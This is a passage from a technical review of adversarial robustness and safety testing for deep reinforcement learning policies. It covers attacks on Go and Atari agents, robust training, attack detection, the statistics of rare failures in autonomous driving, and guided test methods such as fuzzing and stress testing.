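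Their third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The resulting program lost 78% of its games to an attacker using rings.

Training against a known attack works and takes little compute, and the defences also made new attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. However, the defences did not teach KataGo the general idea. Most of the successful new attacks were variants of the same ring, which a human can explain to a novice in a few minutes' play, but KataGo apparently had to learn each variant separately.

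### What robust training promises

Adversarial training exposes a policy to disturbed inputs while it learns. The first versions mixed attacked states into the training data. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting robustness as limited.

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the state-adversarial decision process, added a penalty to the training of Q-value networks. Their method is called SA-DQN, or SA-DDQN when it builds on a common variant of Q-learning. For a state s with preferred action a*, the penalty is

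max( −c, largest value of Q(s̃, a) − Q(s̃, a*) over all s̃ in B(s) and all a ≠ a* ).

B(s) contains every input within a fixed radius of s. The expression uses the input in this set at which another action scores highest relative to a*, and training lowers that relative score until a* scores at least c higher than every other action throughout the set. For the braking policy, with a reading of 30 metres and a radius of 1 metre, braking would have to score highest at every reading from 29 to 31 metres. The margin in that state would then be more than 1 metre.

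RADIAL, a method from 2021, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each Q-value over the set B(s). It penalises overlap between the ranges of better and worse actions, with more weight where the difference in value is large. If the preferred action's lower bound is above every other action's upper bound, this proves that no disturbance within the radius can change the action in that state. Researchers call this approach certified training because the bounds can provide such a proof.

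Other methods train the policy against an opponent. In ATLA, an attacker learns by reinforcement learning which disturbances reduce the policy's reward most over a whole episode, and the attacker and policy are trained in turns. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) explains that this step was needed because the first state-adversarial methods lacked an attacker that could plan for long-term damage, and stronger attacks still defeated them. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a more efficient version, PA-ATLA, whose attacker chooses the worst action to push the policy towards instead of learning a change for every input. These methods provide no proof of robustness, so even after training against strong attackers, the policy may still lose to a new one, as happened in Go.

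Another approach, policy smoothing, adds random noise to the observation before the policy acts. This makes it possible to prove a minimum expected total reward under any disturbance up to a certain size, called the certified radius. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) notes that a larger certified radius comes with a lower certified reward, and proposes a training method intended to improve this trade-off. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) belongs to the same line of work, which seeks performance guarantees as well as better test results.

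These certificates cover only input changes within their radius, which in Atari experiments is typically 1/255 of the brightness range, or one brightness level per pixel. Shifting the screen by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white, a change of 255 levels, so a shift that a viewer would barely notice lies far outside the certified set. A certificate for one state also doesn't cover the next state, and the certified action may be wrong. If a policy mistakenly keeps its speed with 37 metres left when it needs 40 to stop, a certificate at that point would prove only that input changes within the radius would not change this action.

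### Must a robust policy be a worse driver?

The three-state example from Zhang and colleagues suggests that robustness and ordinary performance can conflict. Li and colleagues argue that such conflicts are rare because a small disturbance doesn't change which action is truly best in most states. If they are right, a policy with perfectly accurate Q-values would already be robust, and the weakness must come from errors in training.

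Li and colleagues trace those errors to the usual training objective, which reduces the average error of the Q-values. A low average can hide large errors. For example, a network with an average error of 0.001 over a million states could be wrong by 0.5 in 2,000 of them. They instead train against an approximation of the largest error, and report better scores with and without attacks in Atari games and simulated robot control. Their earlier paper, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), makes the same argument for policies that choose from a fixed list of actions.

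The argument excludes states in which a disturbance changes the best action, on the assumption that they make up almost none of the state space in complex tasks. This is plausible for Atari, where changing pixels by one brightness level hides nothing about the game. It is less convincing for a car whose distance sensor can be wrong by 3 metres. If the car needs 40 metres to stop, true distances of 41 and 44 metres can produce the same reading, but the car must brake at once at 41 metres and can wait at 44. The car passes through this range every time it approaches a stopped vehicle. Better training can't recover information the sensor didn't measure, so a robust policy has to brake early in this range, at a small loss in ordinary performance.

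### Weak points after robust training

Korkmaz tested robustly trained policies in all three studies. In the first, Korkmaz computed patterns on ordinary policies and added them to the input of SA-DDQN policies for the same game. The damage was 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong, compared with at most 0.06 for random noise. Korkmaz set the length of the patterns by how much random noise the policies could tolerate, not by the radius used in robust training. The losses suggest that the protection ends soon beyond that radius, but they don't contradict the certificates, which apply only within it.

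The results for natural changes are more mixed than the central claim that ordinary training produces more robust policies than adversarial training. Korkmaz tested SA-DDQN, RADIAL and ordinary policies in BankHeist and Pong. At the strengths chosen for the main comparison, all three lost nearly their whole score under most changes. Blur in BankHeist was an exception, with damage of 0.003 for SA-DDQN and 0.98 for the ordinary policy.

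The evidence against robust training comes from a second test, which varied the strength of the image changes. Raising the brightness setting by any amount from 3.1 to 20 ruined the adversarially trained policy's performance but had a negligible effect on the ordinary policy. Korkmaz found similar patterns for contrast, rotation and compression. The proposed explanation is that computed attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, so a policy trained to resist them can become more sensitive to broad, smooth changes such as brightness.

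In the third study, Korkmaz applied the eigenvector method to SA-DDQN policies in four games. These policies still had sensitive pixels, but in different places from those of the ordinary policies and in tighter clusters. In RoadRunner and Freeway, sensitivity also varied far more from moment to moment than under ordinary training. Because the comparison uses standardised gradients, it shows that the sensitivity is more uneven but not whether its peaks are higher in absolute terms. If they are, a test that samples a few moments could easily miss them.

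The first and third studies can both be right, even though one finds that robust and ordinary policies share sensitive directions and the other finds that their sensitive directions differ. A policy with thousands of inputs can have many sensitive directions, and robust training may change which one affects the policy most while leaving it vulnerable to an old one.

Researchers who develop robust training have mostly accepted these findings. Li and colleagues cite the 2023 study as showing that even the best robust policies remain vulnerable, and propose a better training objective. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) comes closer to explaining the vulnerability. It studies changes to the environment itself, such as altered starting conditions, and notes that SA-DQN, RADIAL and similar methods assume a different kind of threat. On this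 view, the methods work against the threats they were designed for, and it is a mistake to assume that a "robust" policy also resists other kinds.

The broadest recent comparison is more favorable to robust training than Korkmaz's work. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 robust and 6 standard methods under 220 kinds and strengths of disturbance, in simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. On a scale where 100 is a reference score for good performance, the robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and by 5.1 under the harshest. Both groups performed worse as the disturbances grew, and the robust methods lost about half their lead under the harshest ones, where it would be most useful.

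A method's stated purpose was a poor guide to its strengths. A version of ATLA built to resist false observations also did best against altered actions. When Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances, the two strongest robust methods fell below half of their normal scores. In a separate test, a robot policy that works from camera images kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest blur. Brightness changes, which were very harmful in Korkmaz's games, barely affected it. That policy learned from demonstrations rather than reward, but the contrast suggests that weak points found in one policy may not apply to another.

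### Detecting a disturbed input

If training can't remove every weakness, a system might still detect when someone is exploiting one. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen built a detector based on how attacks work. An attacker searches near the current input for a point that makes the wrong action look good, and usually stops where further small steps bring little improvement. The local curvature at such a point tends to differ from that at an ordinary observation.

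The detector takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, predicts the new cost by linear approximation and compares the prediction with the actual cost. The difference measures curvature. The normal range comes from an undisturbed run, and the detector raises an alarm when an observation's curvature falls too far outside it. This needs one gradient and two evaluations of the network, so it is fast enough to run at every decision.

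When set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary observations, the detector caught at least 99% of fast-gradient attacks in all seven games and between 71% and 99% of Carlini–Wagner attacks. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen then redesigned the attack to evade their detector while keeping at least 90% of its effect on the policy. Detection fell to between 38% and 85%, depending on the game. This still compares well with an older detector, which caught under 2% of attacks designed to evade it.

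A 1% false alarm rate would be a problem for a car. At ten decisions per second, it means one false alarm every ten seconds on average, and the car can't brake hard each time. The detector also relies on traces of an attacker's search, which glare, blur and sensor drift don't leave.

### From games to vehicles

These experiments show that a policy trained with deep reinforcement learning can have very high average performance and still have serious weak points. The mechanism is not specific to games, because driving policies also rely on networks that extrapolate to inputs they never met in training. However, the size of the effect may differ in driving. An Atari screen never shifts by a pixel during normal play, so an ordinary policy has no reason to learn that such a shift is irrelevant. A car's camera shakes constantly, and a policy trained on its images would have met thousands of small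 shifts. Many driving policies receive a list of objects instead of images, and blur affects them only if it makes the perception system miss an object or report a wrong position.

The game results also give little evidence of how often a weak point would cause harm on the road. Korkmaz disturbed every frame of an episode, which resembles a misaligned camera more than a brief reflection. An error that loses an Atari game would not necessarily crash a car, which has physical inertia and usually has time to correct an error. In Go, a trained attacker deliberately steers towards the failure region and reaches it in most games. In traffic, where such a region would come up only by chance, that might happen once in many millions of miles, or never.

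KataGo's patches failed because attackers could train against each new version and find another variant of the attack. Rain and low sun don't change in response to retraining, so a carmaker that retrains its policy after each failure might make lasting progress against natural causes, though not against a determined attacker.

After ruling out the type of network as the cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely source of the weakness in Go programs, because a program that only plays copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that those copies avoid. This applies to driving more directly than the other findings from Go, because Sisask and colleagues and Cornelisse and colleagues also trained their driving policies by self-play. Real streets have drivers who hesitate, reverse out of a junction or stop for no visible reason. A policy trained this way may handle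 such drivers badly, and its results against its own copies would not show this.

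## Why do ordinary tests miss these failures?

Some failures are so rare that a test of realistic length probably won't include one. Others cannot occur in the test because the scenarios, recordings or simulator leave out whatever triggers them, so more testing of the same kind doesn't help.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

The failure rate is the probability of an unsafe outcome per mile, hour or episode under the conditions of actual use. Suppose it is p per mile, and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−np). To have 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a tester needs a test so long that a car with rate p would get through it cleanly at most 5% of the time:

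e^(−np) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 20 ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p.

To support a claim of less than one failure per million miles, a vehicle must drive three million miles without a failure. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million miles.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied this kind of calculation to road deaths. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred test cars more than twelve years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that a car's death rate is 20% lower, at 0.87 per 100 million miles, would take about 5 billion miles, because chance alone can produce a difference of that size in a shorter test. Kalra and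 Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety, at least for deaths and injuries.

The death rate for human drivers has hardly changed since. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) puts it at 1.10 for 2025. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. At 1.02, the required distance is about 294 million miles.

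In 2016, Paddock told Automotive Fleet that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By September 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the fleet adds about 50 million miles a quarter, which means it covers the 2016 record every two or three days. The 275-million-mile test is now within reach for one company, although 5 billion miles would still take more than twenty years at the present pace. But these miles come from passenger service on public roads. Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could demonstrate before release, and that has changed much less.

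A large fleet also encounters failures that a test missed. Suppose a policy has a failure region that a car encounters once every 10 million miles on average. A 10-million-mile test has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of never encountering it. A fleet that drives 200 million miles, about a year's driving for Waymo, encounters it about 20 times. If the policy has fifty such regions, the test will reveal about 32 of them. Even if the developer repairs all 32, the other 18 will still cause a failure about once every 540,000 miles.

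### The curse of rarity

Rarity also makes it harder to train a safe policy. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that most driving data contain almost no information about dangerous situations, because these are rare and arise from a vast number of combinations of weather, road layout and behaviour. They write that techniques for learning from unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, while the ratio in driving often exceeds a million to 1.

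During training, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights using an average over a batch of examples. If one example in a million is safety-critical, 99.9% of batches of 1,000 contain none. The ordinary examples contain no information about avoiding a crash, but they add random variation to the average. Liu and Feng prove that, under two assumptions, the variance of this average is at least a million times what it would be if the algorithm set the ordinary examples' contributions to zero. They assume that the ordinary contributions cancel out on average, and that a contribution's typical size doesn't depend on whether the example is critical. They expect the second assumption to hold mainly at the start of training, when the weights are still random.

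The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous situations to learn from. Training mainly on critical examples would help, and Chae and colleagues used a simple version of this for their braking policy by keeping a separate store of collisions. But someone has to recognise the critical examples first, which is hard for a kind of failure nobody has seen.

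The curse explains why a developer can fix common mistakes quickly but make very slow progress on the last few. It has not kept driverless cars off the road, as Waymo's mileage shows.

### Average scores and familiar situations

Researchers often compare policies by average reward, which can hide rare crashes. Suppose a cautious policy scores 90 in every episode. A faster one usually scores 91 but crashes once in 10,000 episodes, scoring −100. Its average is 90.98, so it ranks first. A test of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing no crash, in which case even a tester who counts crashes will prefer the faster policy. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind found that 36 of 50 policies for a simulated humanoid never failed in random tests, so those tests could not rank the 36.

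Test scenarios also tend to come from the same source as training scenarios, often the same simulator with the same settings. A good score then means only that the policy handles situations like those it trained on. The test is narrower still because the policy mostly reaches states that its usual actions lead to. Lan and colleagues' humanoid robots seldom fell in ordinary runs, and more such runs would not have revealed how often the robots fell after one policy took over from another.

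### Replayed traffic and missing triggers

Many tests, including those by Lu and colleagues and by Cornelisse and colleagues, put the policy into recorded traffic that cannot react to it. Waymo calls this insufficient in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) and compares it to stepping into a video.

In a recording, a driver might wait at a junction while an oncoming car passes. If the policy edges out instead, a real oncoming driver might have to swerve into the next lane. But in the replay, the oncoming car passes exactly as before, and the test counts as a success unless the two cars touch. Replay also creates false crashes. If the policy brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the recorded car behind may drive into it. A tester who dismisses all such crashes as artefacts will also dismiss those that needless hard braking would cause on a real road.

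Waymo addresses this with a simulator in which the surrounding traffic reacts. The test results then depend on how closely the simulated drivers resemble real ones. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of a roundabout where one car is circulating and another is about to enter. If the simulated cars keep different distances from each other than real cars do, the simulator can underestimate how often they crash, making the policy under test look safer than it is.

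A simulator may also omit the condition that triggers a failure. The policy that brakes at 42 metres when it needs 40 passes every run if the simulated range sensor is exact. After a billion simulated miles without a failure, the 3 ÷ p rule would put its failure rate below 3 per billion simulated miles, but a real sensor that reads 3 metres too long could still cause a crash. The rule is valid only for the conditions tested, and these runs did not include sensor error.

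Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles, but says that driving without a human in the car reveals new situations that simulations may miss. The company has an interest in presenting its road experience as irreplaceable, but its record supports the claim. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company recalled its software in 2025 because cars had driven past stopped school buses, and that it paused driverless freeway rides in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones.

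### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two networks can get the same test score for different reasons. Suppose every stopped vehicle in a simulator has its brake lights on. One network learns to brake when the distance ahead is short, and another learns to brake when it sees red lights. Both pass every test in that simulator. On a real road, only the first brakes for a broken-down lorry with no lights.

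D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out data, which are unseen examples from the same source as the training data. Nothing in the process favours the network that uses the right cue, so arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights, determine which network it produces. To detect this, the researchers trained networks that differed only in such details, confirmed that they scored about equally on held-out data, and then ran stress tests on inputs chosen to probe particular behaviours. The stress-test results differed between networks in every application they tried, including image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

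This divergence distinguishes underspecification from a simple mismatch between training and use. If the training data were wrong for the job, all the networks should fail in similar ways. Instead, some did well and others badly, and the standard test could not distinguish them.

D'Amour and colleagues studied networks that learn from labelled examples rather than reward. Their explanation should also apply to reinforcement learning, since many policies can earn equal reward in a simulator, and Lan and colleagues' robots settled into different sets of states when only the random seed changed. If so, a developer who retrains a policy cannot assume that the new network has the old one's strengths, even if their test scores match. It would also mean that choosing the network with the right behaviour need not reduce ordinary performance.

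### Why coverage measures say little

In conventional software, testers often measure code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests have run, because a line that never ran may contain an unseen bug. A standard neural network, however, runs the same multiplications and additions on every input, and its behaviour depends on the weights used in them. One test can therefore bring code coverage to 100% without checking how the network behaves on other inputs.

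Neuron coverage adapts the idea by counting the neurons that at least one test has activated above some threshold. But a failure may depend on a combination of neurons. Let D again be the Q-value of braking minus the Q-value of keeping speed, and suppose that with an obstacle ahead

D = 1 − 0.6h₁ − 0.6h₂.

The neuron h₁ rises from 0 to 1 in strong glare, and h₂ rises from 0 to 1 in heavy spray. In one test with glare alone and another with spray alone, D is 0.4 and the car brakes. The car passes both tests, and coverage is complete because each neuron has been activated. With glare and spray together, however, D is −0.2 and the car keeps its speed. Testing every combination of active and inactive neurons would catch this case, but a network with 1,000 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

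### What a software update does to the evidence

The 3 ÷ p rule assumes that the car stays the same throughout the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test miles support a reliability claim only if the same version of the software drove them. Waymo describes continuously collecting data, retraining its models and validating them, so its 271 million miles come from many versions.

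Most updates presumably improve the car, so discarding all the earlier test miles after each one would be excessive. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much those miles still count. In their example, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that the old version is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80% about 170 million.

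The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor had strong grounds for confidence in the old version before it drove, but is only 80% confident that the new one is no worse. The same calculation applies to an unchanged car that moves to a new city.

### Can other evidence replace miles?

The figure of 69 million miles comes from a Bayesian reply to RAND by Zhao and colleagues. A Bayesian assessor starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it as the miles accumulate. Zhao and colleagues suppose that, before any road test, the assessor is 90% confident that the car's death rate is a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses only this belief and assumes the least favourable case for everything else. It therefore assigns the remaining 10% probability to the car being only slightly worse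 than human drivers, because such a car is the hardest to expose.

The odds that the car is safe therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Every mile without a death slightly favours the safe car. After n such miles the odds are

9 × e^(1.08 × 10⁻⁸ × n),

where 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ is the difference between the two death rates per mile. They reach 19 after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure.

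The saving therefore depends on whether the initial 90% confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a backup system that is simple and contains no machine learning, so that it can be verified by conventional methods. Waymo's cars have a separate layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, but the company describes this layer as AI-based too, which makes such confidence harder to establish.

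When deaths occur during the test, the conservative method can need more miles than RAND's. RAND's method needs 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, and about 43 deaths would be expected over that distance. With 43 deaths and the same 90% starting belief, the conservative method needs 79 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues also reject the popular shortcut of extrapolating the falling rate at which human test drivers take over from the car. They consider such trends useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims.

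These calculations still treat each mile as independent and equally risky, although failures may cluster, for instance during a foggy week. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to tests where one failure makes the next more or less likely. The records also have to be detailed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that allows or blocks the car's planned action. A log may record that the monitor erred four times in 50,000 decisions, but not whether it blocked safe actions or allowed dangerous ones. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

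Measuring near misses can also reduce the miles needed for testing, because they are much more common than crashes. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses a continuous measure, the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive, instead of recording only whether the car crashed. Suppose this time falls below one second once in 10,000 miles, and one in 1,000 such events ends in a crash. The crash rate is then one in 10 million miles. A million-mile test would contain about 100 near misses, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 20%, but probably no crashes. In a longer version of their article, Liu and Feng (2022) want to include near misses in the training data too, because a network trained only on crashes never learns what a successful escape looks like.

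The estimate depends on the accuracy of the one in 1,000 figure, which has to come from another source, and it assumes that crashes happen in the same kinds of situations as near misses. That assumption is reasonable for a car that habitually follows too closely, but doubtful when a small change in the situation can take the policy from braking normally to not braking at all. A car with such a policy could drive for millions of miles with few near misses and then hit a stopped vehicle at full speed.

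## Which test methods find the hidden failures?

Guided tests find failures much sooner than random ones because the tester works out where the policy is likely to be weak and starts tests there, rather than waiting for a rare situation to come up. In one experiment, this cut the number of simulated episodes before a humanoid robot's first fall from 110,000 to 33. But no single method finds every failure, and some find hundreds of crashes that are nearly all alike.

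### Learning from a policy's weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues ran that experiment, and several later methods use its central idea. They tested policies in two simulated tasks. In the first, a car drives round a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In the second, a humanoid starts in a random standing pose and has to stay upright. The tester chooses only the track or the pose and doesn't intervene after that. Ordinary tests could have drawn any of these tracks or poses, so the failures don't depend on altered inputs like those in the Atari attacks.

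A network could learn which starts lead to failure, but it needs examples of failures to learn from. The median humanoid policy failed once in 110,000 episodes, and its whole training took fewer than 300,000. Uesato and colleagues therefore took examples from the training record, because a policy fails much more often while it is still learning. For each training episode, they kept the start, the stage of training, the amount of random exploration and the outcome. They then trained a separate network on these records to predict the probability of failure from a given start.

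The search draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and scores them all with the predictor, which takes almost no time. It then runs the policy on the highest-scoring one and repeats with a fresh batch until the policy fails. The median driving policy failed after 5 guided episodes, compared with 1,000 random ones. For the humanoid, the figures were 33 and 110,000. The expected time to a humanoid failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

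Random testing can miss such a failure even on a very large budget. With a failure rate of 1 in 110,000, the chance that 300,000 random episodes contain no fall is

(1 − 1/110,000)^300,000 ≈ e^(−2.73) ≈ 0.065.

A tester who ran as many episodes as were used in training would therefore have about a 6.5% chance of missing the problem. With 10,000 episodes, the chance is 91%.

This is why random tests found no failure in 36 of the 50 humanoid policies mentioned earlier. The policies were snapshots from different stages of training, and the last was not the most reliable because the failure rate didn't fall steadily during training. The snapshot chosen using guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

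Uesato and colleagues also tried the simpler method of rerunning every start that had caused a failure in training. This often beat random testing, but one of the five humanoid policies had learned to handle all of those starts and still fell from others.

### Turning failures into a failure rate

A guided test produces far more failures than ordinary use would, so the raw count does not measure the failure rate in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving less weight to failures in situations that the test made more common.

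Suppose 1% of tracks have a sharp bend, and the car crashes on 1 in 100 of those and on no others. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester who runs 1,000 episodes and puts a sharp bend in half of them can expect 5 crashes. Sharp bends were 50 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, so each crash counts as a fiftieth. That makes 0.1 crashes in 1,000 episodes, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. In general,

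estimated failure rate = average of c × p(x) ÷ q(x) over all tests,

where c is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, p(x) is the probability of start x in ordinary use, and q(x) is its probability in the test. Uesato and colleagues chose starts in proportion to p(x) times the square root of the predicted failure probability, which gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are right.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true rate. This holds even with a poor predictor, provided that every start that can fail has some chance of being selected. But a single run of the test can be badly wrong. If the car also crashes on 1 in 10,000 of the gentle tracks, its true failure rate is about 2 in 10,000. The 500 gentle episodes have a 95% chance of containing no crash, and the estimate then stays at about 1 in 10,000, half the true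 rate. In most of the remaining runs, a single gentle crash, with a weight of almost 2, raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000.

Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value, 95% of the time, took 750 guided episodes on the driving task, compared with 11,000 random ones, and 15,000 on the humanoid task, compared with 510,000. This reduction is much smaller than the one for finding a first failure, because an accurate estimate has to include every important kind of failure, not just one.

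### Do weaker versions fail in the same way?

The method assumes that earlier versions of a policy fail in ways related to the final version's failures, though not necessarily as often. Suppose an early version crashes on 10% of sharp bends and 1% of gentle ones, and the final version on 0.1% and 0.01%. The early crash rates are a hundred times too high for the final version, but a tester can still use them to see that sharp bends are riskier. But if the final version handles bends well and now crashes on long straights because it has learned to drive faster, a tester relying on the early crashes will choose the wrong tracks. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient in such a case.

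*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows a partial check of whether training logs predict the final policy's failures. The study reran most of the starting conditions logged during the training of three policies, this time with the final policy. The outcome changed for 2% of starting conditions in a parking task, 8% for a humanoid and 10% for a small self-driving car. These percentages are small because most starting conditions led to a pass both times. Judging by the published counts, about 60% of the logged failures in the parking and humanoid tasks became passes, and over half of the final humanoid policy's failures had been passes in the log.

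The individual failures changed a great deal, but the log was still a rough guide to where to find them. In 50 tests of the parking policy, random testing found an average of 0.5 new failures, while the best combination that learned only from the logged starts and outcomes found 11.2.

That combination comes from Indago, a tool by Biagiola and Tonella. Indago trains a failure predictor on the log and then looks for starts with high predicted risk. It either adjusts one start repeatedly or uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the most promising candidates. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) adds the goal of making the starts differ from one another. This addresses a weakness in Indago, whose search begins from recorded failures and can return to them. Xu and colleagues note that earlier evaluations counted such repeats as discoveries.

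Their own method, DreamTest, also uses the observations and actions logged at each step. It learns to predict how an episode will unfold, generates several possible versions, and averages their predicted chances of failure. It found 14.5 new failures in 50 parking tests. In the self-driving task, it found 12.2, compared with 6.8 for the best competing method.

### Other ways to guide the search

STARLA, another search method, needs access to the policy's Q-values. It uses them to group similar states, trains a classifier to recognise sequences of states that tend to end in failure, and uses a genetic algorithm to find more such sequences. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) adds a measure of how closely the policy rates its possible actions, on the grounds that failures often start at a decision boundary. Its search found far more failures than the methods it was compared with, but these were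 unfair divisions of reward within a team, not crashes. A search that favours states with closely rated actions could miss failures in states where the network rates the wrong action well above the others.

Fuzzing means making small random changes to test inputs and checking for crashes. A fuzzer for a driving policy starts with a set of traffic situations, moves a car slightly in one of them, runs the policy, and keeps the new situation if it seems likely to lead to a failure. MDPFuzz bases this choice on the reward and on how unfamiliar the resulting states are.

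CureFuzz, presented in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024), instead uses two small networks to measure how unfamiliar a state is. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to copy its output on the states seen so far. When the copy is poor, the state is probably new. CureFuzz favours situations that are new, that earn the policy little reward, or in which a tiny change at the start leads to a very different end. Neither fuzzer needs access to the policy's internals, but both need the states and rewards from each run.

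Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system could fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treats the simulator's random events, such as sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles, as the actions of a second agent. Reinforcement learning trains this agent to cause a failure through the most probable events possible. For example, a collision that needs two independent 1-in-100 events has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the search ranks it above one that needs a single 1-in-a-million event. Lee applied the method to a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A variant finds failures that occur in one system but not another, which could show what a software update has made worse.

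*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found likelier failures with deep reinforcement learning than with a conventional tree search. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes two practical drawbacks of the early version: it had to read the simulator's internal state, and it needed a separate run for every starting situation.

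The probability of the most likely path to failure can also be far lower than the overall failure rate. A car might have one path to a crash with a probability of 1 in a million, and 10,000 others with a probability of 1 in 10 million each. The search would report the first, but the others together are a thousand times as likely.

### Traffic trained to expose a car's mistakes

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies importance sampling to whole traffic scenes. The simulated cars around the vehicle under test mostly drive as human drivers do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a trained network makes one of them brake or change lanes to challenge the vehicle. The network sets the probability of each such move, so the tester knows how much more often it occurs than in natural traffic and can weight any crash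 accordingly.

Training this network is hard because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments and joined the rest together. They first tried this on a simpler task, in which the surrounding cars only had to cause as many crashes as possible. Training on all the data made no progress, but training on the critical 0.7% of time steps succeeded.

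The main simulation used 400-metre drives on a two-lane motorway. In natural traffic, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives, and measuring this rate to within 30% took 190 million drives. With the trained traffic, the same measurement took 91,000 drives, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in about 1 in 310 of these drives, and each crash counted on average as about 1/20,000 of a crash in natural traffic.

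Feng and colleagues also tried a version in which the network learned only from the traffic it was currently generating. Crashes became much more frequent during training, but the resulting test underestimated the true crash rate, so a testbed that causes many crashes can still make a vehicle look safer than it is.

They also drove a real automated car on two test tracks, one for motorway and one for urban driving, while a computer fed it virtual traffic. This tests real brakes, steering and delays. But a camera can't see a virtual car, so the set-up presumably reveals little about glare or blur. "Unbiased" here means only that the crash rate matches the one in simulated natural traffic. If real drivers behave differently from the simulated ones, both rates are wrong.

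### How the methods compare

Researchers who introduce a new test method usually report that it works best. In a task with a walking robot, He and colleagues found 658 crashes with CureFuzz and 126 with MDPFuzz. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzers with random testing on the same machines and got the opposite result, with 1,000 for CureFuzz and 11,945 for MDPFuzz. They used a newer version of MDPFuzz, after a replication study had shown that simpler rules often worked better than its original ones. CureFuzz also discards its starting situations quickly, and it ran out of them within the first eight hours of a twelve-hour test.

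The table gives their averages over five runs in CARLA, a city-driving simulator. The last column counts groups of crashes in which the car moved in similar ways.

| Method | Crashes in 12 hours | Share of tests that crashed | Kinds of crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 157 | 6.6% | 6.2 |
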